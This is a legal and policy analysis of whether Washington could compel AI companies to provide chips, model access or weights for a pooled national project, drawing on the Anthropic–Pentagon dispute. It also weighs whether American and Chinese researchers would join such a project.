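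## Could Washington make firms hand over chips and model weights?

The president can probably force cloud companies to put a national AI project ahead of their other customers, as long as the Defense Production Act (DPA) remains in effect. He has a weaker but plausible case for making a developer let the government use its model on the government's terms. No existing law clearly lets him demand a copy of the weights, with the code and methods behind them, and a developer that refused would have a good chance of persuading a judge to block the order. Congress could give him that power, but the government would then have to pay for what it took.

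| Demand | What the government would get | Does the firm already sell it? | Best existing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority on chips | Computing time in the firm's data centres | Usually | DPA Title I |
| Access to a model | Answers from a model that the firm or its cloud provider runs | Yes, under terms of use | DPA Title I, if an order can override those terms |
| Weights, code and methods | A copy that the government or a rival could run, change and build on | Almost never | None that clearly applies |

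### How Title I works and when it expires

Title I gives the president two powers. The priorities power lets him require a company to accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. The allocations power lets him decide how companies divide materials, services and facilities among different uses. Commerce Department rules have made the priorities power routine. An agency marks a contract as "rated", and the supplier normally has 15 working days to accept or reject it, or 10 if the contract has the highest rating. The supplier can't charge more for a rated order than it charges other customers. Wilfully disobeying an order is a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of only $10,000. The government can also ask a judge to enforce the order.

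A contractor with a rated order must place rated orders with its own suppliers, so the government could use the DPA to pool rival firms' resources. If the government gave OpenAI a rated contract to train a national model, OpenAI could place rated orders with Google or SpaceX for the chips.

The stopgap funding law printed in the Congressional Record (2026) moved the expiry of most of the DPA, including Title I, from 30 September to 11 December 2026. Trump signed it on 2 September, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline*. At the start of December, Congress had not agreed on what would follow. CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* reported that another stopgap appeared inevitable and that the White House had suggested one lasting until 31 March. The September law extended the DPA in a separate section, so a new stopgap would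 keep Title I in force only if it also included an extension.

Congress has let the Act lapse twice in the past 40 years, most recently in October and November 2025, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. During a lapse, agencies can't sign new rated contracts. They can arguably still place rated orders under umbrella contracts that already have a rating, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*. A government that wanted a pooled training run would therefore do well to sign its main contracts before the Act expires.

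A bill to renew the Act until 2031 would let the president use Title I only during a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency. This would be a small obstacle to an AI project, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. A House committee approved the bill 41–0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

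### Taking priority on chips

Computing time fits Title I fairly well, because the Act covers services and facilities as well as goods, and cloud companies already sell computing time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, so the government could take away most of the chips they use by sending a few rated orders to the companies that own the data centres, without sending OpenAI or Anthropic an order.

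Section 707 of the Act would give the owners some protection if customers sued. It shields a company from damages when it breaks a contract to obey a DPA order. It is one of the few provisions of the Act that do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025). In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that an aircraft maker could use this defence for jets it delivered late because of military orders, even though officials had made some of their requests informally.

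Chips that a company keeps for itself are harder for the government to claim. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order for something it produces only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the quantity or share it sold. Google could argue that the chips it reserves for DeepMind fall under this rule. Even if a court agreed, it might still let the government claim the share of Google's machine-learning compute that goes to its cloud business, which is about half.

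The president could try to reach the rest through allocations, for example by telling each owner to set aside a fixed part of its capacity. But to control the general distribution of a material in the marketplace, he must first find that it is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that he can't meet defence needs any other way without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. He could probably make both findings for AI chips, because demand exceeds supply. The statute requires them only for controlling general distribution, although the Congressional Research Service's 2026 report describes them as a condition for any use of Title I. Agencies rarely use the allocation power, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep masks and gloves from leaving the country.

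### Running a firm's model

A rated order for access to a model would put the government ahead of other customers when capacity was short. A pooled project could use that access to generate training data, grade answers or distil the model into a new one. The model would still run on the developer's computers, and its weights would stay there.

The difficulty is that developers' terms of use generally forbid customers to train a competing model on a model's answers, and some restrict military uses. Commerce's rules let a supplier reject a rated order if the buyer won't accept its regular terms of sale, and a developer would say its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the rule covers only matters like price and delivery. It could also rewrite the rule, since Commerce wrote it under the president's authority.

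Asking a developer to drop a contract clause also differs from asking it to retrain a model that refuses certain tasks, because retraining requires the company to make a product it doesn't sell, while dropping a clause requires no engineering. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, made a similar distinction in the online journal Lawfare in February 2026 and thought forced retraining would be harder to defend.

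The government has some precedent for ordering a product to its own design. In the 1960s, it used the DPA to buy the herbicide Agent Orange from chemical companies, and the military prescribed the formula. But those companies already sold similar herbicides. In 2016, the FBI asked a court, under a different law, to make Apple write software to unlock a terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way in before any higher court could decide whether the government can compel a company to write code.

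### Why patent and copyright law doesn't reach the weights

A federal law, 28 U.S.C. 1498, lets the government use any patented invention or copyrighted work without the owner's permission. The owner can't get an injunction and can only sue the government for compensation. The law also covers contractors working for the government with its consent, so a lead lab could use a rival's patented training method on a national project. Even the threat of overriding a patent can be effective. During the anthrax attacks of 2001, the health secretary suggested he might override Bayer's patent on the antibiotic Cipro, and Bayer cut its price by nearly half.

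But section 1498 doesn't require anyone to deliver anything. A patent is public, so the government can read it and build the invention. Training code is copyrighted but secret, so the government would need to get a copy before it could use the law. It isn't settled whether weights qualify for copyright, because software calculates them and American copyright requires a human author.

Developers mostly protect their weights, data recipes and records of failed experiments as trade secrets, information that is valuable because its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Section 1498 doesn't cover trade secrets. Another law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's trade secrets unless a law authorises it. An official who obtained Google's weights for a security test and then gave them to OpenAI could lose their job and face up to a year in prison.

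Title I doesn't fill the gap very well either. A developer that had never sold its weights could cite the rule on products made for its own use to refuse an order. Even a valid order for all its documents wouldn't cover what its engineers had never written down.

### Seizing them without Congress

The DPA originally let the president requisition property, but Congress allowed that part, Title II, to expire in 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. A president who wanted to seize weights would have to find another law or claim that his office gave him the power.

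President Truman tried the second approach on 8 April 1952, when he ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him 55 days later, in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Six of the nine justices agreed that he needed authority from Congress. Title II still existed, but the government had avoided it because it thought the procedure too slow. A president who seized an AI company's weights today would be claiming a power that Congress has since allowed to expire.

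Truman could return the steel mills when he lost in court. A government that lost a case over weights after 55 days could delete its copies, but it couldn't make its engineers forget what they had learned or easily remove the weights' influence from any model they had trained. That would give a judge good reason to block the transfer before it happened.

Some seizure powers survive, including one in the Selective Service Act that lets the president take over a plant if its owner refuses an order for articles or materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the Energy Department. A data centre might count as a plant, but no court has decided whether weights are articles or materials, and a model that also served commercial customers wouldn't meet the exclusive-use condition. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the usual basis for sanctions, would be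 a poor basis for taking an American company's model, because it applies to property in which foreigners have an interest and the Supreme Court refused in February 2026 to read it as a power to impose tariffs.

A new law would be much safer. Congress took comparable control of nuclear technology in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which banned private ownership of fissionable material and created a board to set compensation for patents. But Democrats won both chambers in the midterms and will take control in January 2027, so Trump would need their votes to get similar power over AI companies.

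### What the government would owe, and when

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property under this rule. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides, and Congress later let the agency use one company's data to judge a rival's application. The Court held that this could be a taking for data submitted between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data submitted after the law changed, because by then Monsanto knew the terms.

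A future law might require every developer to deposit its weights as a condition of some federal permission. A company that accepted the permission would have a weaker claim to compensation. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat selling raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of a farmer's crop. A developer would argue that selling an AI model isn't a special benefit either.

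Under *Monsanto*, a court also normally won't delay or block a taking that Congress has authorised if the owner can sue for compensation afterwards. But a court can stop the president if he lacks authority.

| Basis for the demand | Could a judge stop the transfer? | What the parties would argue about |
|---|---|---|
| A new law that authorises the taking and allows suits for compensation | Usually not | The amount, with interest from the date of the taking |
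| A DPA order for weights | Possibly within weeks | Whether the Act covers them |
| A presidential order without a law behind it | Probably | Whether the president has any power to give it |
| Section 1498 | No, but it doesn't produce a transfer | Payment for using a patent or copyrighted work |

For chips, existing leases give a rough price. In their 2026 contracts with SpaceX, Anthropic initially agreed to pay about $3,800 per chip a month and Google about $8,400. At those prices, a million chips for a 100-day training run would cost between $13 billion and $28 billion. The Pentagon asked Congress for about $30 billion for all its DPA activities in fiscal 2027. If the government seized a data centre instead of renting it, it might also have to compensate the owner for lost customers. The Supreme Court required this in *Kimball Laundry v. United States* (1949), after the Army took over a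 laundry in Omaha for the war.

Weights are much harder to value. Courts try to measure what the owner lost, not what the government gained, and a developer whose weights the government copies still has the original. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 billion before a better one replaced it. If an intelligence agency used a copy only for secret work, the developer might lose a $500 million contract. If a lead lab used the copy to build a competing product, the developer's earnings might fall to $4 billion, a loss of $6 billion. In *Monsanto*, the Court said that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives its owner over competitors, so the government would owe the most compensation if it shared weights among rivals.

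If Washington took a whole company, it would at least have a share price on which to base compensation, but that price can move quickly. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion at its November offer price of $83 a share. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and were trading at about $87.63 before the market opened the next morning, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a repost of a news article. On Adevărul's valuation, using the higher of those two trading prices instead of the lower would add about $430 billion to the bill. Government officials had also spent months attacking the company, and its lawyers would ask the court to ignore any fall in value caused by the taking itself.

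### Who else has a claim on a lab's assets

Ordering a developer to hand over its chips and models might not be enough, because other companies have rights to them. Under the agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI and had rights to use its models and products until 2032. Its rights to confidential research methods were due to end sooner. If the government gave OpenAI's weights to a competitor, Microsoft could also claim a loss.

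Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Amazon and Google, which are both investors in the company, and also leases chips from SpaceX. Some cloud companies have borrowed against their chips, so a lender may have the right to seize them if the cloud company stops paying. When the government takes property that several parties have a claim to, those parties can argue about how to divide the compensation without delaying the taking.

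These arrangements could sometimes help the government. A developer might fight an order for years, but a cloud company that depends on federal contracts and runs the same model for its own customers might comply. The developer could still sue the cloud company. Section 707 would protect the company only if the DPA order was valid or no court had yet ruled it invalid, so its lawyers would want a clear written order before it copied anything.

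### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The closest test so far was a dispute over the second demand, access on the government's terms. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had a $200 million contract with Anthropic, the first frontier developer to put its models on classified networks. Anthropic prohibited the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

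In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog post that takes its dates from a later court opinion. Anthropic refused on 26 February. In a public statement that day, Amodei said the department had threatened both to declare the company a supply chain risk and to use the DPA to force it to remove the safeguards. He pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Claude was a danger and the second that it was essential.

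Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat. On 3 March he determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal from Pentagon systems within 180 days. The Pentagon also barred contractors from using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work. It relied on two procurement laws, and the two lawsuits that followed had opposite results.

| | California case | Washington case |
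|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713, from a 2018 act on supply chain security |
| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| Main reasoning | Enforcing contract terms in good faith isn't sabotage by an adversary, and the department had retaliated against Anthropic's speech | Training restrictions into a model "manipulates" it, whatever the motive |

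In the California case, Judge Rita Lin had already granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March, 23 days after Hegseth's determination. A developer challenging a DPA order could hope for a similarly quick ruling. But Anthropic's win didn't restore its Pentagon business, because the second designation stayed in force. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that the Washington court agreed the department had skipped procedures it should have followed before acting, but treated this as harmless because the result would have been the same. In a dispute over a pooled project, similar reasoning would benefit a government that acted first and completed the required procedures later.

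The ruling also depended on how developers make models. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the government version of Claude after delivery. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. By that logic, the government might distrust any model from a reluctant developer, even if it had a full copy of the weights.

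Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing in its petition that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (quoted in The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The administration opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

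Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on 20 November that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk. The order didn't cover other agencies, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), so they could still work with the company. If the Pentagon ran a pooled project, it would have to reverse its order before it could make Anthropic the lead lab or even use Claude to write training data.

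Neither court decided whether the DPA could have forced Anthropic to cooperate. The dispute suggests why an administration might prefer to exclude a company, since that punishes it and frightens other developers without requiring any help from its engineers. But a pooled project would need that help, so the government could use exclusion, its easiest form of pressure, only as a threat.

### Broad and narrow readings of the Act

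The case for reading the DPA broadly starts with its text, which lets the president act when he "deems" an order necessary or appropriate for national defence. The Act also defines materials to include technical information that goes with a product. A lawyer could argue that weights are a product, a training recipe is the technical information that goes with it, and a data centre is a facility. This reading supports Hastings-Woodhouse's suggestion that a president could direct nearly all frontier compute to one project.

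Presidents of both parties have stretched the Act. Biden used its information-gathering powers in 2023 to make developers report very large training runs. Republicans complained that he was using a law about production to regulate software, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. In June 2026, Trump invoked the Act's section on voluntary agreements to address munitions shortages, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

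Those who read the law narrowly point out that Congress wrote Title I for buying goods ahead of other customers and Title II for taking property, then let Title II expire. If Title I allowed the president to demand a company's most valuable secret, he would hardly have needed Title II. The Supreme Court also said in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of vast economic and political significance. An order to transfer models worth hundreds of billions of dollars would surely be such a decision.

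The narrow reading is more convincing for weights and methods, because the broad one would let the government use an ordinary purchasing power to seize property, a power Congress gave up. The broad reading is more convincing for chips, because the government would be buying a service that companies already sell. Access to a model falls between these cases, and the result might depend on the judges. The majority in Washington gave "manipulate" its widest meaning and deferred to the Pentagon on national security, while Judge Lin held the government closely to the statute's wording. A similar disagreement over Title I could take months to reach the Supreme Court.

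### Why a minority stake wouldn't give the government control

The government could also try to become a shareholder. In August 2025 it agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, most of which Intel was already due to receive in grants. It has used DPA money to invest in mining companies, and the renewal bill would set conditions for such investments. In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a different kind of public ownership, a fund that would give citizens a share of the growth from AI.

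None of these would let the government move chips or weights into a national project. A shareholder owns part of a company but none of its assets. Directors decide what the company does with its property, and they must consider all its shareholders. The government got no board seat with its Intel shares and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

A stake in an AI developer can bring little control. Court filings reported in 2025 showed that Google owned 14 percent of Anthropic but had no voting rights or board seats. Microsoft owned almost twice as large a share of OpenAI, but its access to OpenAI's models came from a licence agreement. The government could negotiate for a similar licence without buying shares.

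Buying a majority of Anthropic's shares at the November offer price would cost more than $750 billion. Even 10 percent would cost about $150 billion, five times the Pentagon's whole DPA request. The government got almost 80 percent of the insurer AIG in 2008 in return for an emergency loan, but AIG was about to collapse, whereas Anthropic raised about $81 billion from investors when it went public. A government that owned a majority could appoint directors who favoured pooling, but the remaining shareholders could sue if it gave the company's weights to a competitor without fair payment.

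A "golden share", which carries special powers regardless of its size, would be more useful. The government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025 and can use it to block decisions such as closing certain plants. But it could demand that share because Nippon Steel needed its approval to buy the company. An AI developer that isn't selling itself to a foreign buyer can refuse. Even if the developer agreed, the government couldn't use a veto to make it train a model with its rivals. The contract would have to grant that power as well.

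## Would the researchers go along?

Most American AI researchers would probably join a pooled project that kept their pay and colleagues. A classified military project would lose many of them, some because they objected and more because they couldn't get a security clearance. Chinese researchers can't protest as openly or leave the country as easily, though they can change employers or put in less effort. Researchers' willingness matters because even a government with all the chips and weights would need people who know how to train a model.

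### How many people know how to do it

Much of this knowledge comes from experience. When a model's error suddenly jumps during training, for example, engineers must decide whether to wait, return to an earlier checkpoint, skip some of the data or look for a faulty chip. Newcomers with the same code and logs could learn to make these decisions, but their mistakes might waste weeks of computing time.

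No lab says how many of its staff could manage a frontier training run, and the credits on technical papers are only a rough guide. OpenAI credited about 280 people in its 2023 report on GPT-4. DeepSeek listed about 200 for its V3 model in 2024, including data annotators and business staff, while Google named more than 3,000 for Gemini 2.5. The differences probably reflect how generously each company gives credit as much as how many people it needs. A reasonable guess is that each lab has a few hundred important people, of whom a few dozen would be very hard to replace.

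Ideas for better training may be easier to pass on. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists. It reports that frontier researchers generally thought some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. These sources are anonymous, and ideas that valuable must be rare. But if the researchers are right, a pooled project would need only a few willing people from each rival to learn that rival's best ideas. It would depend much more on the lead lab's own engineers, who would have to keep the training run going.

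### Signing a letter and leaving a job

Staff at American labs have protested several times since 2018, but very few of those who signed letters are known to have resigned.

| Episode | Signed | Known to have left | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Project Maven contract, 2018 | Nearly 4,000 | Nearly a dozen | Google let the contract end in March 2019 |
| Sam Altman's dismissal from OpenAI, November 2023 | 747 of 770 | Three senior researchers, briefly | OpenAI reinstated Altman |
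| Google DeepMind letter on military contracts, May 2024 | About 200 | None reported | Google continued its military work |
| Joint Google and OpenAI letter, early 2026 | Nearly 1,000 | At least one senior OpenAI employee | Both companies signed deals with the Pentagon |
| Google letter on classified work, April 2026 | About 1,000 | Several | Google kept the deal |
| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | More than 1,300 | The signatories made no threat to leave | OpenAI endorsed the statement |

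Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. According to Gizmodo (2018), nearly 4,000 Google employees, about 5 percent of the parent company's workforce, signed an internal petition against it. On 1 June 2018, about three months after the contract became public, the head of Google's cloud business told staff that the company wouldn't renew the contract. But The Intercept (2018) reported that Google would keep working on the project until March 2019. The protest succeeded, but a 100-day training run would have finished long before the work stopped.

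OpenAI's staff won much faster. After the board dismissed Altman on a Friday in November 2023, 747 of the company's 770 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement* names three senior researchers who had already left and reports that Microsoft promised jobs to everyone else. Altman was chief executive again within a week (Hetzner, 2023). The threat was believable because nearly everyone made it and another company with plenty of chips was ready to hire them. Employees also had money at stake, because the dismissal put a planned sale of their shares at risk.

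Pooling would weaken researchers' threat to move as a whole team to a competitor within days. If all the leading labs worked on one project, their staff would have no other American frontier lab to join. They could still retire, teach, start a company or move abroad, and many could afford to.

In the 2026 dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, staff at its competitors supported Anthropic. More than 100 Google AI employees asked their chief scientist to adopt the same limits as Anthropic, and staff from Google and OpenAI signed a joint open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". The Decoder's *Google Deepmind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* reported 175 Google and nearly 50 OpenAI signatures. Anadolu Agency's *OpenAI ve Google çalışanlarından Pentagon'un yapay zeka taleplerine karşı açık mektup* later reported more than 600 from Google and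 90 from OpenAI, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* subsequently put the total at nearly a thousand.

The letter didn't stop either company. OpenAI signed a Pentagon contract, though Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. In April Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. Nearly 600 employees signed a separate letter against that deal, and more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed it openly, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Google told its staff that it "proudly" worked with the military.

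Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, asked current and former employees why they had less influence than in 2018. They blamed layoffs and managers' hope that AI would replace some engineers. Google had also closed many of the internal mailing lists and the social network that staff once used to organise, and some employees didn't know about the contract because Google had never clearly announced it. Organising could be even harder in a secret national project.

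Several people left Google over the deal. René Mayrhofer, who ran security for the Android phone system, told colleagues in May that he was a pacifist and couldn't see how to stay, according to Mint's *Google promised never to build AI weapons*. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, quit after spending months trying to prevent the deal. Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, resigned in October, and Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026) quotes a BBC report on further departures. None of the three was publicly known for leading Gemini's main training runs, so their resignations are weak evidence of whether Google could train its next model.

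Staff can also hold back work without leaving. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported that Liguori used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after Google announced the Pentagon contract. In London, 98 percent of the DeepMind union members who voted backed a bid for union recognition that would cover about 1,000 staff. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the campaign planned "research strikes", in which staff would refuse to work on core products such as Gemini. The union also wanted each employee to have the right to refuse projects on moral grounds. Google replied that DeepMind's staff as a whole had not voted and that the process was at a very early stage.

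### Military work and work with a rival

These protests are better evidence about military work than about pooling, because employees objected to weapons, surveillance or a change of leader, and none of the letters was about having to work with a competitor. Opposition to military work is not unanimous either. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* puts the 200 people who signed the 2024 letter at about 5 percent of the lab's staff. Some of the other 95 percent may have stayed silent to protect their jobs, but most kept working after Google signed a much broader contract two years later.

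Researchers seem more relaxed about working with rivals, and many have already worked for more than one of them. OpenAI's staff were ready to move to Microsoft together, and employees of Google and OpenAI wrote a joint letter. But merging two research groups can cause friction even within one company, as it did when Google combined its Brain and DeepMind teams.

The "Pacing the Frontier" statement brought even more rivals together. When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories on 28 July, in *Pacing the Frontier*, it had 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymous. Willison later gave the total as 1,324. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed the statement. According to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, the signatories wanted the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development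 if that became necessary, but they didn't ask any company to slow down yet. OpenAI endorsed the effort as a company, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Some of these people might welcome a single project if it had the power to stop when a model became dangerous, but might refuse to join one meant to beat China as fast as possible. Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control them, and a pooled project with several times the compute could make that happen sooner.

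The choice of leader could matter to researchers as much as the project's purpose. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with how it was run, and many of their employees chose Anthropic for its safety policies. When OpenAI's board approached Amodei about a merger during the 2023 crisis, he reportedly declined. According to Futurism, Altman has since said it might be better if building AGI "were a government project", though he thought this unlikely. If the government put Altman in charge of one, OpenAI's staff would probably follow him, while some of Anthropic's would probably leave.

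### What the law lets an employer or a president do

American employers can't stop staff from leaving. Most employment is "at will", meaning either side can end it at any time without giving a reason. Some contracts include non-compete clauses, which bar former employees from joining a competitor, but California won't enforce them, even if they were signed in another state. A company can sue someone who takes its code or confidential files, but if a hundred engineers resign and take nothing with them, it has little recourse.

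English courts enforce reasonable non-compete clauses, which gives Google more control over DeepMind's London staff. Business Insider reported in 2025 that DeepMind had paid some departing researchers to stay away from competitors for up to a year. Such payments keep the researchers' knowledge from a rival but don't get any work out of them.

The president has little more power over individual workers than their employers do. The Defense Production Act lets him put defence contracts first, but that power excludes "contracts of employment". The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour except as punishment for a crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court struck down a law that in effect let the state punish workers for leaving a job after taking an advance on their wages. The government could therefore offer researchers a bonus for staying until the end of a training run, but it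 couldn't jail them for resigning.

Conscription is the main exception. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1918, but the president's authority to draft people ended in 1973, so Congress would have to pass a new law. The Selective Service System, the agency that would run a draft, has a standby plan for conscripting doctors and nurses. Congress could approve a similar plan for AI engineers in a war. But a conscripted engineer could work slowly or recommend experiments unlikely to succeed, and an officer would struggle to tell this from honest failure.

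### Clearances and citizenship

A classified project would probably lose more people to its entry rules than to protest. Only American citizens can normally hold a security clearance, and a senior researcher told Harris and Harris that "well over 50%" of researchers at the leading American labs were born abroad and that a "pretty high portion" of lab employees were Chinese nationals. Those are one anonymous person's estimates, but public data suggest something similar. MacroPolo, a think tank, found that 38 percent of leading AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had taken their first degree in China and 37 percent in the United States. But where people studied isn't the same as their citizenship, and many researchers born abroad have since become Americans.

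Suppose a lab has 400 important researchers, of whom 220 were born abroad and half of those have become citizens. A strict citizenship rule excludes the other 110. If a tenth of the remaining 290 citizens refuse classified military work, and a tenth of those who agree fail the vetting or give up on it, the project is left with about 235 people, or 59 percent. More than a third of the citizens would have to refuse for refusals to remove as many people as the citizenship rule.

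Clearances also take time. In early 2025 the government took about eight months to process a typical Top Secret clearance and four to five months for a Secret one. A training run could start and finish in that time. Officials can grant interim clearances sooner, and some researchers already have clearances from earlier government work. Harris and Harris report that several security professionals think the Top Secret process is too slow and overlooks useful public and commercial data.

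Harris and Harris recommend a faster process and an executive order allowing labs to hire and dismiss people based on its results. They would also expand the Limited Access Authorization programme, which lets some foreigners work with certain secrets. But their security measures would include monitoring staff's communications and inspecting their personal phones and laptops. They expect this to slow research and frustrate researchers, and some researchers would surely leave.

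They justify this scrutiny by arguing that Chinese intelligence officers pressure researchers through relatives in China. That danger is real, but the scrutiny could also drive those researchers away. Yu Xie and colleagues found in 2023 that more scientists of Chinese descent had left the United States after the Justice Department began its China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage. A project that excluded Chinese-born researchers could lead some of the most sought-after ones to work in China instead.

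The Manhattan Project employed foreign scientists despite the security risk. Enrico Fermi ran the world's first nuclear reactor for it in 1942, two years before he became an American citizen. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, gave the bomb's design to the Soviet Union. A pooled AI project could classify only its military applications and final weights, so that staff without security clearances could still do most of the research on data and model design. But those staff would know many of the methods that a spy would want.

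### China's travel restrictions

China has done more to keep its researchers at home. The Information reported in March 2025 that DeepSeek's parent company held some employees' passports. In 2026 the government restricted foreign travel for leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, as it had long done for nuclear scientists and executives of state companies.

In September it extended these rules to some families, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips abroad, and officials plan to add more people to the list. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", according to The New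 Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). A researcher would therefore struggle to emigrate with their family if the government objected.

Bloomberg's sources link the tighter controls to Chinese officials' fear of losing people and technology, which grew after Meta bought Manus for $2 billion. Manus was an AI start-up that had moved from China to Singapore, and Beijing eventually ordered Meta to undo the deal. The restrictions may also encourage some engineers who want international careers to go abroad sooner, before they become important enough to need permission.

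Travel restrictions keep people in the country but don't assign anyone to a project. The two countries' employment rules differ less than their travel rules.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Resigning | At any time in most jobs | Normally with 30 days' written notice |
| Joining a competitor | A contract can't forbid it in California | A contract can forbid it for up to two years, for senior staff and others with access to secrets, if the employer pays compensation |
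| Going abroad | The government can rarely stop a citizen | Leading AI staff need approval, and the government can ban them from leaving |
| Protesting together | Staff can write open letters and form unions | Staff can join only the official union federation, and organisers risk arrest |

### How Chinese researchers can resist

Chinese researchers change employers often enough to worry their managers. Zhou Chang, who had led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, moved to ByteDance in 2024, and Alibaba took him to arbitration over his non-compete clause. Luo Fuli worked on DeepSeek's V2 model before she joined Xiaomi, where she leads the MiMo model team. Lin Junyang, Qwen's technical lead, announced his resignation in March 2026. Others move to China from American labs, as Yao Shunyu did when he left OpenAI and became Tencent's chief AI scientist in 2025.

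These moves spread know-how between companies without a government order, but they could also damage a pooled project. If Beijing chose Alibaba as the lead lab, DeepSeek researchers who didn't want to work for Alibaba could look for jobs at smaller companies outside the project. The government could tell those companies not to hire them, but then the researchers would stay only because they had no alternative.

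Patriotism would help persuade Chinese researchers to join. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China couldn't always follow others in AI and needed to contribute original work. His staff have weaker ties abroad than most researchers at American labs. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, studied about 200 contributors to DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked outside China. But researchers can want their country to succeed and still prefer their own team's approach, or an employer that pays in shares.

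Nobody has reported a Chinese letter like those at Google. This is the best evidence that refusal is an American problem, but it doesn't show that Chinese researchers all agree, because anyone who organised such a letter would risk their career and perhaps a prison sentence. Some Chinese technology workers did protest when it was safer. In 2019, programmers used GitHub, an American code-sharing website, to complain about "996" schedules, which meant working from 9am to 9pm, six days a week. More than 200,000 accounts marked the page as a favourite, though some belonged to people outside China.

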